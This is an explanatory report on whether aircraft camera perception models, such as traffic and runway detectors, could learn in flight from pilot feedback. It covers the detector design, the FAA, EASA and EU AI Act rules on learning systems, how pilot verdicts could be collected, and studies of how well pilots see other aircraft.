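# Updating Aircraft Perception Models in Flight from Pilot Feedback

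## Cockpit perception models and what a pilot could tell them

A perception model is a computer program that turns sensor data into statements about the world, such as "aircraft at two o'clock" or "runway ahead". In aircraft, the data come mostly from cameras. Engineers make such a model by machine learning, which means they adjust the program on many example images until its answers match those people gave for the same images, rather than writing rules for what an aircraft looks like. Several companies want to put perception models in cockpits to help pilots. A pilot who looks out of the window can often tell whether the model was right. That raises the questions of whether the pilot's judgement could correct the model in flight, and how much of the evidence that the system is safe would still apply afterwards.

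Detecting other traffic from light aircraft is the use closest to market. FOCA's *Sunny Swift* (2026), a safety bulletin of the Swiss aviation authority, reports an average of six fatal mid-air collisions a year, with 13 deaths, in the member states of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). A camera needs no equipment on the other aircraft, whereas established warning systems such as the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) rely on compatible equipment that a glider or drone may lack.

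### From camera image to alert

EASA and Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops avionics with machine learning, studied one such detector in a joint project in 2020 and 2021. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024), the public version of the project's report, describes a camera on the nose of the aircraft that takes colour images of 4,290 by 2,800 pixels. Conventional software blanks out the parts that show the aircraft itself, evens out the colour channels and cuts the picture into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, which makes 54 tiles if they do not overlap. Each tile goes to a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters, learned in training, over the image in many layers. For each object it detects, the network returns a rectangle around it (the bounding box), a category such as fixed-wing aircraft, rotorcraft or drone, and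 a confidence score between 0 and 1.

The network usually divides a total score of 1 among the possible categories, including "no object", and the designers have to decide which scores count as a detection. In one of the report's examples, a box scores 0.4 for fixed-wing, 0.2 for rotorcraft, 0.1 for drone, 0.1 for unknown and 0.2 for no object. With an alert threshold of 0.5, this box doesn't count as a detection if the designers apply the threshold to the highest-scoring category (0.4), but it does if they apply it to the combined score for every category except "no object" (0.8). A lower threshold catches more aircraft but also produces more false alarms.

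A tracker, also conventional software, joins detections from successive images into a track. The track starts as tentative, and the system outputs it only after the tracker has confirmed it. If the network detects nothing in some images, the tracker can continue the track by extrapolating the movement. About once a second, the system sends its current tracks, with category, relative position, size and time to collision, to the aircraft's traffic system, which merges them with data from other sources for the display. Each alert the pilot sees therefore depends on many outputs of the network and on software that involves no machine learning, and either may cause a false alert.

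An aircraft several nautical miles away takes up only a couple of pixels in the camera image, according to Daedalean. Hughes reports in *Aerospace Testing International* that PilotEye, which Daedalean developed with the American avionics maker Avidyne, can detect a Cessna 172 at two miles and has a forward camera with a 60-degree view. If that camera had the image width given in the EASA report, one pixel would cover about 0.8 metres at two miles, and the Cessna's 11-metre wing would span about 14 pixels.

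The EASA design already leaves some room for the pilot's judgement by sending small cut-outs of the image to the cockpit along with the tracks. These can help the crew find the traffic outside and confirm that a track is correct. But the system does not receive that confirmation. In the report's diagram of the installation, data flow only from the camera to the display.

Runway detection works the same way, from image to box. Aviation International News (AIN) quotes Daedalean's founder, Luuk van Dijk, describing the model's purpose as "seeing that it's a runway and not a road". The result can then guide a landing. Hughes mentions 18 landings that a team from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Daedalean flew in Florida using computer vision. SAE's *How Airbus is Developing Artificial Intelligence for Future Cockpits* (2026) covers Airbus research on runway features as an independent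 source of position. AIN (2025) also reports that business aviation has approached Daedalean about detecting obstacles on the runway, since crews may find animals there at smaller airports. Runways have an advantage over traffic for feedback because they stay in place, and a pilot who lands on one has in effect checked the model's detection.

### Where the products stand in 2026

PilotEye probably has the longest certification record of any product, and its target date has slipped year after year. In about 2023, Hughes reported that the target was certification within the year. In late 2024, AIN gave the target as the end of 2024. In *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*, Scerri (2025) reported that Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, was aiming for the end of 2025. When the regulators had finished two of their four audits, AIN (2025) reported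 that the company wanted to certify two versions to assurance level C, PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters. Assurance levels run from A, the strictest, to E, and set how rigorously a company must develop an airborne item according to the harm its failure could do.

In October 2025, *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the American aircraft owners' and pilots' association AOPA, reported that no safety-critical AI product had yet been certified in civil aviation. Destinus (2026), a maker of unmanned aircraft, announced in January that it had completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs and that work on pilot assistance for civil aircraft would continue. In September, *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) listed PilotEye among the AI applications for general aviation, which covers private and other non-airline flying. No report of a certificate seems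 to have appeared by early October 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA is moving toward requirements for particular domains.

Lindahl (2025) describes ViSafe, a research system from Carnegie Mellon University that lets small drones avoid other aircraft using only cameras. NODAR already sells FlightView, which measures distance with two widely spaced cameras and sounds a warning in the cockpit when the time to collision falls below a threshold.

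### Learned models and learning models

The numbers that training adjusts are the model's parameters, and a network of this kind has millions of them. During training, the computer runs an image forward through the network, compares the output with the label that a person gave, and expresses the difference as a single number, the loss L. It then works backward through the layers to find how the loss depends on each parameter w, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the rule is

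new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w,

where ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with that parameter and η is a small step size. Inference is the forward run alone: an image goes in, boxes and scores come out, and the parameters stay as they are.

Cima and colleagues assign learning and inference to different computers. The learning environment, on the ground, must support both the forward and backward passes. The inference environment, in the aircraft, needs only the forward pass, but must run it in real time and to the standard of safety-critical equipment. An aircraft that learned in flight would need to run the backward pass, or a substitute that takes less computation, on board. It would also need something to compare the model's output with, which the pilot could provide.

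The FAA distinguishes learned models, whose parameters are fixed before the flight, from learning models, whose parameters change during operation. PilotEye uses a learned model. Gouverneur told Scerri that Daedalean trains the algorithm on one dataset, verifies it on a separate one, then locks it and loads it into the aircraft.

A perception system can adjust itself automatically in flight without learning. FlightView realigns its two cameras with every frame because vibration and temperature bend the airframe. This realignment doesn't change what counts as an obstacle, which is what a pilot's feedback would address.

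### Conditions that the training data lacked

Tests of a learned model measure how it performs on images like those in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data it was trained on. For example, if all the training flights took place between spring and autumn, a snow-covered valley would present the network with unfamiliar white ground, hard-edged dark patches and light from below. It may put a box around a dark rock or miss a white glider against the slope. A new type of aircraft can have a similar effect. An air taxi with a wing and eight rotors resembles neither the aeroplanes nor the helicopters in the training set.

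One protection is to define the model's operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it is meant to work and for which its makers tested it. For their detector, Cima and colleagues list visual flight rules in good weather, daylight from one hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset, a height of at least 300 feet above the ground and bank angles of up to 60 degrees, among other limits. The list does not include ground cover, so a flight over fresh snow at noon could meet every condition and still differ greatly from the training data.

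Another protection is to collect training data from varied places. Gouverneur told Scerri that Daedalean has divided the world into regions and gathers data over Europe and the United States, from deserts to mountains. This surely helps, but any dataset will contain few examples of rare conditions. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists unusual weather, equipment failures and incomplete sensor data as conditions that may change how a model behaves. In such cases the pilot may know something that the training data did not contain.

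### What a pilot could supply, and when the model could change

The most basic feedback a pilot can give is a verdict that one of the model's outputs was correct or incorrect. This takes one press of a button but provides little information. For example, if a pilot marks an alert for a fixed-wing aircraft as incorrect, the verdict doesn't show whether the object was a helicopter, a bird or a reflection on the windscreen.

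A full correction names the right answer, such as "that is a bird". This gives the training rule a definite target, but it takes more of the pilot's attention and requires the model to have a category for the answer. The example scores in the EASA report cover only fixed-wing, rotorcraft, drone, unknown and no object, so a bird would have to go under "unknown" or "no object" unless the engineers add a category.

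Pilots can give verdicts and corrections only in response to an alert. If the model misses an aircraft, the pilot has to report it unprompted, with a call such as "glider, twelve o'clock, slightly high". This gives only a rough location. One clock position spans 30 degrees, which is half the width of PilotEye's forward view, or over 2,000 pixels at the image size in the EASA report, and the glider may be only fifteen pixels wide. Before the report can serve as a training example, a person or a program has to find the glider in the image and mark its bounding box.

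A system could also infer approval from the pilot's behaviour, without asking. A turn soon after an alert suggests that the traffic was real. This takes none of the pilot's attention, but pilots turn for many reasons. A pilot who keeps flying straight may have judged the alert false, seen the traffic and judged it harmless, or never noticed the alert.

Whatever feedback the pilot gives, the model could be updated at three times. During the flight, the onboard computer would change the model's parameters soon after the feedback, and the same pilot would use the updated model on that flight without an engineer reviewing it first. Between flights, a computer on the ground could retrain one aircraft's model on that aircraft's own feedback, with hours available for testing. For a fleet release, the manufacturer gathers data from many aircraft, trains and tests one new version, and installs it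 across the fleet.

Daedalean issues updates as fleet releases. AOPA says that the company tests and validates updates before mechanics install them during ground maintenance, and Hughes reports several releases a year to the partners who flew with its evaluation kits. When Scerri asked whether data from users would be used to improve the product, Gouverneur answered that the company was not doing so yet but could consider it.

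### A worked example, and the case for learning in flight

An invented traffic detector in a light aircraft helps to put sizes on all this. None of its figures describes a real product. The detector gives 20 alerts in a two-hour flight. Its precision, the share of alerts that are real aircraft, is 80%, so 16 alerts are real and 4 are false. Its recall, the share of real aircraft that it detects, is 95%. If each detected aircraft causes one alert, there were 16 / 0.95 ≈ 16.8 aircraft to detect, and the detector misses about 0.8 per flight, or five in six flights. (The recall has a parallel in a company claim: Daedalean (2021) said that its system tracked more than 95% of intruders.)

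The pilot in the example answers 30% of the alerts, or 6 per flight, and 10% of those verdicts are wrong whether or not the alert was real, which makes an average of 0.6 wrong verdicts per flight. Six verdicts are very few for training. Hughes puts Daedalean's collection at 1.2 million images from 7,000 encounters, with human analysts identifying the aircraft in them. Because the pilot gives verdicts only on alerts, they provide information about the system's precision but not about the aircraft it missed.

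Since there is so little data, the case for in-flight learning has to rest on timeliness. In the AOPA article, Gouverneur considers it an advantage that PilotEye always produces the same output from the same input, but that includes wrong outputs. No two camera images are quite alike, but a frozen model that mistakes a dark rock on a snowfield for an aircraft will probably make the same mistake at the next snowfield, and keep making it until landing, even though the pilot recognised it the first time.

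Suppose that the 4 false alerts in the invented flight share one cause, and that correctly rejecting any of them removes the later ones without harming anything else. If the pilot rejects the first, 17 alerts remain, 16 of them real, and precision rises from 80% to 94%, the best possible result. But the pilot answers only 30% of alerts and gets a tenth of the answers wrong, so each false alert has a 27% chance of being correctly rejected, and the expected saving is about 1.3 false alerts a flight. A higher alert threshold might remove as many, but it would lower recall somewhat everywhere, while an update could in principle suppress only the alerts caused by rocks.

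The gain could matter more for missed aircraft, but pilots would have to report the misses. A pilot who reports a glider the model missed has already seen it, but on a good soaring day other gliders of the same shape and colour will be circling under the same clouds, and the model may well miss those too.

Retraining on the ground comes too late for the current flight, and a fleet release may come too late for the season, since the snow has often melted by the time the new version arrives. AIN quotes Stephane Fymat of Honeywell Aerospace making a more general argument, that learning from the world might make aircraft systems "less brittle" and perhaps cheaper to build or maintain. Fymat also welcomed the fact that autonomous machines can be perfectly deterministic, because that makes them easier to certify.

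## What aviation regulators accept and what they leave open

A company that wants approval for a perception model has to show an aviation authority that the model is safe. The methods for doing this were developed for software that people write line by line, and they assume that the aircraft flies with the same software the authority approved. Updating the model from a pilot's verdicts would break that assumption but leave some steps of the approval intact, and those steps affect what a designer could still propose.

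### How regulators approve conventional software

Approval starts from the harm a failure could do. Engineers consider what would happen to the aircraft if a function stopped working or gave wrong information, and classify each failure condition as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or having no safety effect. On large aeroplanes, these classes correspond to assurance levels A to E. ARP4754B, an industry guideline for developing aircraft and their systems, describes how to assign a function's level to the hardware and software that carry it out.

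Authorities accept more risk on smaller aircraft. The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* suggests that level D may be appropriate on a small drone even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control. For a traffic detector, the level it needs depends largely on how far the pilot relies on it. Pilots who fly visually still have to look out of the window, so if the detector misses a glider, they are in roughly the same position as they would be without it. An aircraft that turned away from traffic by itself would probably need a stricter level. Daedalean's target for PilotEye is level C, which corresponds to a major failure condition.

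The level then determines how much work the software needs. DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software, lists 71 objectives for level A, 62 for level C and 26 for level D. Much of the work concerns traceability. Suppose the system has to warn the pilot of any aircraft less than 40 seconds from collision. The developers derive software requirements from this, then more detailed ones (how to calculate the time to collision, for instance), then code and tests. A reviewer can trace every requirement to code and a test, and every piece of code back to a requirement, which exposes functions that no requirement calls for. The developers also measure how much of the code their tests execute. At level C the tests must execute every statement.

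Finally, approval applies to one identified configuration. The developers give each version a unique identifier and keep everything they need to rebuild it. Two aircraft with the same part number have the same software, and a mechanic can check this. If the developers change anything, they analyse what the change affects and repeat the relevant tests.

Under an exception in DO-178C, developers may designate a component as user-modifiable. The operator can then change it without a new review by the authority, within limits that the developers set at the original approval. The developers must protect the rest of the software from changes to that component. A neural network updated from pilot feedback could qualify for this exception only if the aircraft stayed safe with any parameters that the feedback might produce.

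### What breaks when the parameters change

Updating a perception model in flight doesn't change its assurance level, because that level depends on how a failure would affect the aircraft, not on how the software was developed. But the safety analysis now has to include the possibility that an update makes the model worse.

Traceability is lost even before the aircraft takes off. The FAA points out that the designer of a neural network can't derive its parameters from higher-level requirements or trace them back to those requirements. For example, no requirement explains why one parameter among millions has the value 0.031. Measuring test coverage doesn't help much either, because a network runs nearly the same instructions on every image. A single photograph of an empty sky could execute almost every statement without testing whether the network can recognize a glider.

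For a learned model, regulators want to fill this gap with evidence about the training data and tests of the finished model. Updating the model in flight undermines both, because the training data would then include images and verdicts that no engineer has reviewed, and the parameters in use would no longer be the ones that engineers tested.

Updating the model in flight also means that aircraft no longer share a fixed configuration. A fleet of 100 aircraft with the invented traffic detector, each making 100 flights a year, would produce 60,000 versions a year if pilots gave 6 verdicts a flight and every verdict changed the model. Updating once per flight would still produce 10,000. The part number would identify only the version each aircraft started from. Investigators would need to know which parameters were in use at the moment of an accident, so the aircraft would have to store either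 those parameters or every verdict and image needed to recalculate them.

The software that performs the updates would itself become airborne software, but much of it is conventional. Developers can write a requirement such as "no update may change a parameter by more than 0.001", trace it to code and test it. They can therefore assure the update procedure by familiar methods, but they can't use those methods to show that the updated model still detects aircraft.

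### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned models, which it calls "learned AI". These regulations require equipment to perform its intended function and the designer to reduce the risk from failures to an acceptable level, whatever the technology. The guidance that supports the regulations has a gap, because parts of it, such as the software standards, don't suit neural networks.

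A manufacturer may train a learned model further on data recorded in service and install the new version, provided that each version goes through safety assurance. The FAA sees a tension between how quickly service data can reveal deficiencies and how often the manufacturer can issue corrections, because each correction must be assured. It wants future methods to make the assurance effort proportionate to the revision.

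With learning AI, the FAA writes, "it is not possible to qualify each version", so the safety case has to cover the learning itself. The designer must build assurance into either the operating environment or the learning process. The first might mean an independent system that checks the model's outputs or tests each update before it takes effect. The second might mean showing in advance that no permitted series of verdicts can produce an unacceptable model. There are too many series to test them all. With six verdicts per flight, each "correct" or "incorrect", ten flights allow 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, different series, even if the alerts are the same each time. The designer would need to show that the effect of any verdict is limited, however many follow.

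Two of the hazards the FAA names apply directly to pilot feedback. A learning system may adapt in a way that degrades its performance, and it may learn information that is inaccurate or doesn't generalise. In the invented flight, a tenth of the pilot's verdicts are wrong, and even a correct verdict about one dark rock may teach the model something false about dark aircraft. The FAA expects such cases to need new mitigation strategies, and says learning systems may need new regulations, for example on active monitoring or recurrent certification. Recurrent certification would resemble the periodic checks pilots take. But a yearly check would reveal little about a model that changes several times a flight, unless something else kept the changes small.

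Updating a model from pilot feedback also makes responsibility harder to assign. The FAA maintains that an AI system can't be accountable, and that its designer and maintainer are responsible unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere. A pilot who presses "incorrect" has no design approval and can't foresee how that feedback will change the model's parameters. By the FAA's reasoning, the designer would presumably be responsible for every version of the model that pilot feedback could produce, including versions the designer has never seen.

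None of this is close to becoming a procedure. The FAA calls assurance methods for learning AI "a lower priority" and says that focused work can't begin until more research is done. It expected the subject to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years, until after July 2027, but thought internationally harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years.

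The FAA's schedule reflects the same priorities. For late 2024, the agency planned a draft policy statement to tell applicants to disclose their use of AI early, and a draft policy memo to list points for discussion. Position papers on particular uses of machine learning were to follow in early 2026, with no date given for advisory circulars. Nothing in the schedule is specific to learning AI. The roadmap is a first version that the agency plans to revise, so these priorities could change.

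Until general methods exist, the FAA agrees on requirements with each applicant in issue papers, which set out how the project will show that it meets the regulations. An applicant whose model learns in flight could presumably do the same, but would have to propose an assurance method along with the product and convince the FAA, which regards the subject as research, to accept that method.

### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

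EASA has published more detail than the FAA. Its central idea is learning assurance. Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* (March 2024) defines this as the planned, systematic work that shows, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements, generalise to data outside the training set and be robust.

EASA and Daedalean worked out a W-shaped development process for machine learning in their joint projects. It adds a second V to the conventional V-shaped process, which has requirements and design down one side and verification up the other. Engineers set requirements for the machine-learning component, collect and prepare the data, plan the learning process, train the model and verify the result. They then implement the trained model on the flight hardware, verify it again there, independently check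 the data and learning, and confirm that the component meets its requirements. In-flight learning would return to data collection and training after the last of these steps, and each update would skip verification unless the onboard computer could repeat it.

Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper* covers offline learning "where the model is 'frozen' at the time of approval" and excludes "online learning processes". The exclusion doesn't ban online learning. The paper isn't binding, and it gives applicants an early view of what EASA may expect. But EASA has already applied its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, the extra requirements it sets where existing rules don't cover a new feature. An applicant with a frozen model therefore has objectives to work toward that an applicant with a learning model lacks.

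EASA limits even frozen models. For supervised learning, in which people label the training data, it will initially accept no components at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, which uses data without labels, it will accept only level D, because the methods for showing compliance are less mature. Designers also may not reduce the assurance level of an item inside the machine-learning part of a system, though EASA intends to revisit this restriction as experience grows.

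The difference between levels C and D could matter if EASA ever allows in-flight learning. Some update methods, known as test-time adaptation, work mainly from the camera images, without labels. If EASA classed such a method as unsupervised learning, its current limit would hold the component to level D, one level below Daedalean's target for PilotEye. Pilot verdicts are a kind of label, but they indicate only whether an output was right, and it is hard to predict how EASA would classify them.

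EASA also grades AI by the authority it has. At Level 1 it assists people, who make every decision. At Level 2 it can select and carry out actions under human oversight, and at Level 3 it has full authority. These grades are separate from the assurance levels A to E. A detector that only alerts the pilot belongs to Level 1, well within Issue 02. Letting the pilot's verdicts change it wouldn't obviously move it to another grade, but learning from them in flight takes it outside the guidance.

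EASA is drafting binding rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, which is a draft rule published for comment. EASA says the notice contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as the first step of the rulemaking task. The notice covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, with other techniques to follow and a second notice planned for 2026. This scope doesn't settle whether a model may learn in flight, because "supervised" and "unsupervised" describe the data a model learns from, and a model can learn from either kind before or after approval.

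In an overview for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists NPA 2025-07 among its recent work but lists no second notice. It also names configuration control as part of the evidence it expects for AI. A model that changes in flight would need a new way to meet that expectation.

The newest text is Proposed Issue 03 of the *Concept Paper*, which appeared in June 2026 and was open for comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds Level 3 applications, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit rules and facts) and reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learner improves by trying actions and receiving rewards, and a pilot's approval could serve as a reward. But EASA could accept reinforcement learning without accepting any parameter changes in flight, because engineers can run all the trials in a simulator, freeze the result and submit it for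 approval like any other learned model.

Issue 03 is also the last concept paper in EASA's present plan. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, give 2024 to 2027 as the period for consolidating the guidance and writing rules. If the final Issue 03 keeps Issue 02's exclusion of online learning, changing that would probably have to wait for a new plan.

One proposal in Issue 03 might indirectly help adaptive systems. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA proposes to lower the required assurance level by one step for AI that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. Certification has traditionally given no such credit. Supporters of in-flight learning may want to claim this credit, since their case rests on a benefit such as the 1.3 fewer false alerts per flight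 in the invented example. They would first have to show that the benefit is real and outweighs any increase in missed aircraft.

### The industry standard

Regulators usually leave the detailed methods to industry standards, as they did with DO-178C. The counterpart for machine learning is a joint project of SAE's G-34 committee and the WG-114 working group of EUROCAE, the European organisation for aviation equipment standards. SAE calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324.

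In its roadmap, the FAA describes the G-34 project as a standard for *learned* AI, gives its date as "TBD", and anticipates further standards for other types of learning. On that description, ED-324/ARP6983 would give designers a method for the model as delivered, but not for later updates from pilot feedback. EASA also intends to draw on the group's work for its own means of compliance, so a narrow standard would leave the same gap in both the US and Europe.

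### How the EU AI Act reaches the cockpit

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, addresses systems that keep learning, but most of it doesn't apply to aircraft directly. EASA explains that the Act affects aviation through Article 108, which amends the regulation on which EU aviation safety law rests. The amendment requires the European Commission to take the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI used as a safety component. NPA 2025-07 responds to that section.

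Article 15, which is in that section, covers feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the input for future operations. Providers of high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they reach the market must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible.

Pilot verdicts could create such a loop. In the invented flight, the pilot answers 30% of the 16 real alerts and gets 10% of those answers wrong, and so rejects a real aircraft about once every two flights (0.48 times per flight). If a pilot mistakes a white glider for a patch of cloud and rejects the alert, the update could suppress alerts for similar gliders. Later verdicts couldn't correct the mistake because the pilot would have no alerts to judge, and the lack of complaints may look like success. An aviation rule that took Article 15 into account would have to require the designer to explain how the system recovers from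 this state.

Article 43 would be more useful to a designer. It requires a new conformity assessment, the Act's procedure for checking that a system meets its requirements, when the provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. But for systems that continue to learn, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

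The EU AI Act's Article 43 exception for changes described in advance comes closer to a legal basis for in-flight learning than anything in the FAA's roadmap. The provider can't know in advance what feedback pilots will give, but could perhaps specify which parameters may change, by how much, and what minimum performance the model must keep. However, Article 43 is in Section 5 of its chapter, which Article 108 doesn't apply to aviation. EASA could write a similar exception into its own rules, but would then need a way to verify that the model stays within the described changes.

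### Which uses of a verdict are open today

Whether a designer can use pilot verdicts under these rules depends on what the verdict changes and when.

| What the verdict does | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft stores it, with the image, for training on the ground | Allowed | The FAA permits designers to train further on data from service |
| It contributes to a new frozen version, for one aircraft or a fleet | Allowed after approval | Each version needs its own assurance, and EASA's limits on the level apply |
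| It moves the alert threshold within a fixed range | Probably allowed | The threshold belongs to conventional software, and the developers can test the whole range |
| It switches between several approved frozen models | Not clearly addressed | No parameter changes, but the system's behaviour does |
| It trains a copy whose outputs reach nobody | Not clearly addressed | The copy learns, but the model in use stays frozen |
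| It changes the parameters of the model in use | No accepted method | The FAA treats this as research, and Issue 02 excludes it |

Of the two unclear cases, switching between frozen models seems more likely to be accepted. With five approved models, an applicant would have to test five sets of parameters instead of 10¹⁸ histories of verdicts, and the switch is conventional software. Every model would be frozen when approved, as Issue 02 requires. The applicant would still have to persuade the FAA that a set of models with a switch counts as learned AI.

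Training an isolated copy of the approved model avoids most of the problem. This is called shadow mode when the copy runs beside the approved model. If the copy's outputs reach neither the pilot nor the aircraft, its failure has no safety effect, so it is level E, for which DO-178C sets no objectives. The designer would still have to show that the copy can't take computing time or memory from the approved model. Once the copy replaces the approved model, it needs assurance like any other new version.

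The last row of the table doesn't rule out all flying. The FAA wants to gain experience with AI on experimental aircraft and small drones, without demanding the level of assurance required for airline service. A model that learns from its pilot could presumably first fly on those aircraft, years before any authority has a method for approving it in a certified aeroplane.

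## Collecting a pilot's verdict and judging what it is worth

Regulators already let manufacturers store a pilot's verdicts and use them to train the model on the ground. Even this works only if the pilot has time to answer and can tell whether an alert was right. The designer decides which alerts to ask about, when to ask and which control the pilot uses to answer, and each choice affects how many verdicts the pilot gives and how many are wrong.

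### Which alerts to ask about

Each alert on the display comes from a track that combines many of the network's outputs, so a verdict can apply only to the track as a whole.

Asking the pilot about all 20 alerts in the invented flight would mean a question every six minutes on average. The designer could instead ask only about the alerts that would improve the model most. *Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with BiTTA, a method for adapting an image classifier while it is in use. BiTTA selects the images on which the classifier is least confident and asks whether its label for each one is correct.

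Information theory supports this choice. The toss of a fair coin provides one bit of information. If a pilot gets 10% of verdicts wrong, a verdict on an alert with an even chance of being real provides 0.53 bits, but one on an alert that is 95% likely to be real provides only 0.12.

Alerts that the model is uncertain about are often hard for the pilot to judge too, because a distant aircraft looks small to both. ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024) reports flight tests that a university research alliance carried out for the FAA. The pilots saw a Cessna 172 at 1.35 nautical miles on average, and rarely beyond 2.5. PilotEye can detect the same type at two miles, so some alerts will probably come before the pilot can see the aircraft. Asking the pilot about an alert at that moment would make them more likely to reject it wrongly.

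Asking only about doubtful alerts also means the answers cannot be used to estimate the detector's precision, because these alerts are false more often than the rest. The designer could also ask about a few alerts chosen at random. At the invented answer rate, asking about one per flight would produce about 30 answers in 100 flights, enough for a rough estimate.

### When to ask, and with what control

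Pilots are busiest at take-off and landing. ASSURE fitted its pilots with eye-tracking glasses, and the report shows that one pilot's gaze made 23 stops across 12 areas of the cockpit during take-off, and 20 stops across only 5 areas in cruise. A single pilot's record is weak evidence, but it fits the usual view that a question can wait until cruise.

The software should also wait to question the pilot until the traffic is no longer a threat, because before that the pilot needs to watch the other aircraft and perhaps avoid it. It could hold the question until the two aircraft are moving apart, but the pilot then has to answer from memory.

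A button lets the pilot answer quickly and silently. It should offer at least three answers: "traffic seen", "looked and saw nothing" and "could not check". With only "correct" and "incorrect", a pilot who never found the traffic has to choose between rejecting the alert and ignoring the question.

Pilots who give feedback by voice can keep their hands on the controls and their eyes outside. They can also report aircraft the system missed, which they can't do with a button tied to an existing alert. But speaking can interfere with radio calls, and speech recognition software can make mistakes.

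Gaze takes no effort from the pilot, but it shows only where the pilot looked. Andrews (1984), in *Air-to-Air Visual Acquisition Performance with TCAS II*, notes that a pilot may "see" an aircraft against complex terrain and fail to recognise it. Gaze timing also varies for reasons unrelated to the alert. ASSURE found, for example, that pilots in sunglasses took longer to fix their eyes on a target. Gaze would be more useful for narrowing the rough clock position a pilot gives when reporting a missed aircraft by voice.

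### Linking the answer to the right image

If the pilot answers a minute after the alert, the software has to find the images the answer refers to. The safest method is to give every track an identifier and attach the verdict to that identifier. The display should highlight the track in question, because two aircraft may have been in view at once.

Matching by time and direction is much less reliable. *Unalerted Air-to-Air Visual Acquisition* (Andrews, 1991) describes tests in which a safety pilot pressed a switch when the test subject saw traffic, which fixed the time to within three seconds. An aircraft in a standard turn changes heading by 3 degrees a second, or 9 degrees in three seconds. With a 60-degree view and an image 4,290 pixels wide, the scene would shift by about 640 pixels, more than the width of one of the tiles that the network examines, so the verdict could be attached to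 the wrong object.

Storage limits how many images the aircraft can keep. An uncompressed colour image of the size in the EASA report takes up 36 megabytes, so saving one image a second for two hours would take about 260 gigabytes. Saving only ten tiles for each of 20 alerts would take less than 0.2 gigabytes. When the pilot reports an aircraft that the detector missed, there is no marked tile to save. For those reports, the pilot's aircraft could keep the last two minutes of full images, at one a second, in 4.3 gigabytes.

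The display could show the stored cut-out with the question to refresh the pilot's memory, but the pilot might then judge the picture instead of recalling what they saw. A Cessna two miles away is only about 14 pixels wide, and a pilot relying on the picture alone knows no more than an annotator on the ground.

*Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint position paper by the European and international pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA, calls for a reliable way to reconstruct what an operator saw at any given time, "without bias from the learning model". If the model changes in flight, rerunning it later on the stored image may produce a different box from the one the pilot saw, so the aircraft would have to store the original output along with the image.

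### How well pilots see other aircraft

A pilot has to find the traffic before judging the alert. MIT Lincoln Laboratory measured how often pilots find traffic with and without alerts, and *Modeling of Air-to-Air Visual Acquisition* (Andrews, 1989) compares the results.

For the tests with alerts, six pilots flew with a TCAS prototype that displayed the direction and distance of an approaching aircraft. They knew that another test aircraft would intercept them from time to time. For the tests without alerts, the laboratory recruited 24 private and professional pilots for what it described as a workload study. Each flew a Beech Bonanza for about 45 minutes and called out any traffic, while a Cessna 421 made up to three passes 500 feet above or below. Only two pilots guessed that the Cessna was part of the test, neither before the last pass.

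ASSURE's newer tests, flown in Mississippi in 2023 and 2024 with 78 pilots, also gave no alerts. The FAA has not finished reviewing them.

| Tests | Alert | Other aircraft | Seen | Typical distance when seen (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrews, with TCAS | Yes | Test aircraft on near-collision course | 57 of 66 (86%) | 1.4 (median) |
| Andrews, without TCAS | No | Cessna 421 | 36 of 64 (56%) | 0.99 (median) |
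| ASSURE | No | Cessna 172, overtaken slowly | 55 of 60 (92%) | 1.35 (mean) |
| ASSURE | No | Helicopter | 33 of 79 (42%) | 0.45 to 1.02 (means by direction) |
| ASSURE | No | Drone with an 18-foot wing | 22 of 50 (44%) | 0.34 (mean) |

The figure for the Cessna 172 is probably high largely because the slow approach gave pilots plenty of time. They saw only 6 of 24 helicopters that approached head-on. Of the 46 helicopters they never saw, 28 passed within 500 feet horizontally. In an earlier project, which ASSURE includes in its analysis, pilots saw 118 of 298 aircraft on crossing paths.

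Andrews's model helps to separate the effect of the alert from the effects of size and speed. The chance of seeing an aircraft in the next second is β × A / r², where A is the area it presents to the pilot, r is its distance and β measures how effectively the pilot searches. For an aircraft on a collision course in clear air, the chance that the pilot sees it between t₁ and t₂ seconds before the collision is

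P = 1 − exp[−(βA / v²) × (1/t₂ − 1/t₁)],

where v is the closing speed. Fitting the model to the tests gave a β of about 17,000 without alerts and 140,000 with them, a factor of eight. Suppose an aircraft presents 70 square feet and closes at 240 knots, and an alert comes 40 seconds before the collision. By 15 seconds before, a pilot with the alert has a 92% chance of having seen the aircraft. A pilot who searches over the same period without one has a 26% chance.

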